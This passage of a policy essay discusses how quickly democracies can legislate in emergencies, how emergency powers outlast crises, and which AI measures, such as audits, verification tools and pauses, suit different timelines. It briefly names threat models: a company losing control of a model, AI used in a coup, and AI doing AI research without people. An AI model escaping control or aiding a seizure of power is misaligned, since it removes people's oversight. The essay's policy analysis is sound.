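### How fast can a democracy move?

In March 1933, five days after Franklin Roosevelt took office, Congress passed an emergency banking law in one day. Britain's Parliament passed its main Covid law in six days in March 2020. The American government has already acted faster still on AI. Weyl and colleagues recount that in 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for everyone.

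In the banking and Covid emergencies, the harm was obvious and most politicians agreed on its cause. AI may never cause an emergency this clear-cut. The Hugging Face break-in was a clear warning, yet Congress had passed no safety law five months later. A gradual loss of influence would be even less likely to become such an emergency.

Preparation also helped. During Covid, Taiwan had online maps that showed in real time where masks were available. Its government and volunteer programmers could work together quickly because they had been building such tools since protests in 2014.

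Emergency powers are also dangerous because they can outlast the emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk until 2015. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and moved several of the powers into ordinary law before ending it in 2017. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents were still renewing it in 2025.

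Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Part of that increase may be due to the crises themselves, or to leaders who declared emergencies because they already wanted more power. But AI could make erosion more likely, because it would keep enforcing emergency powers after human officials had become reluctant to do so.

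The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act could help if a company lost control of a model. A president could also use it against a company that refused to help with surveillance, as Anthropic did in February. Congress could reduce that risk by making each order expire after, say, 30 days unless a court confirmed it, and by barring the government from taking over a model it had suspended. Britain's Covid law is a good precedent, because Parliament limited most of the law's temporary powers to two years and voted on them every six months.

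### What should governments do if they don't know the date?

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* suggests testing policies against scenarios that differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control the best AI. The table does this more simply, varying only the date of parity.

| Measure | Value if parity comes by 2030 | Value if it comes after 2040 |
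|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and outside audits | Early warning of rapid progress | Fewer ordinary failures |
| A rule that police and military AI must obey the law, not one leader | Blocks one of the quickest routes to a coup | Sets the terms before agencies buy |
| Independent appeals, and officials trained to judge AI's work | People can still check the system | Fewer wrongly refused claims |
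| Tools to verify a joint slowdown | An agreement with China becomes possible | Some help against chip smuggling |
| A year's pause in frontier development | Time to pass laws | Delayed benefits for little safety |
| Leading AI models built by democratic allies for $500 billion | Bargaining power when it matters | Models that are soon out of date |

The first three measures are worth taking on any timeline because they cost little compared with the systems they would govern and address faults that automated agencies have already shown. Rehearsals are also inexpensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that everyone from city councils to Congress practice governing in a world where advanced AI is widespread. A tax ministry could handle appeals without its AI for a week to test whether its staff can still do the work.

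The last two help only if parity is near, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely that is. If a year's pause did society 100 units of harm but prevented 400 when parity was near, and did no good otherwise, it would be worthwhile if the chance that parity was near was above 25%. These numbers are invented, and people disagree about the real value of each. A pause by one country would achieve less than a joint one.

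Verification tools are worth building early, even though they might never be used, because negotiators can't quickly agree to a slowdown that neither side can check. Legislatures could prepare similarly by passing laws now that take effect only if a specified condition is met. For example, a law might require a temporary pause if two independent evaluators found that AI was doing most of a company's AI research without people. Legislators could then debate the limits calmly in advance, and the limits could still take effect within days. Legislators would have to choose the evaluators carefully, because companies would press them to find that the threshold hadn't been reached, and a president who wanted emergency powers might press them to find that it had.
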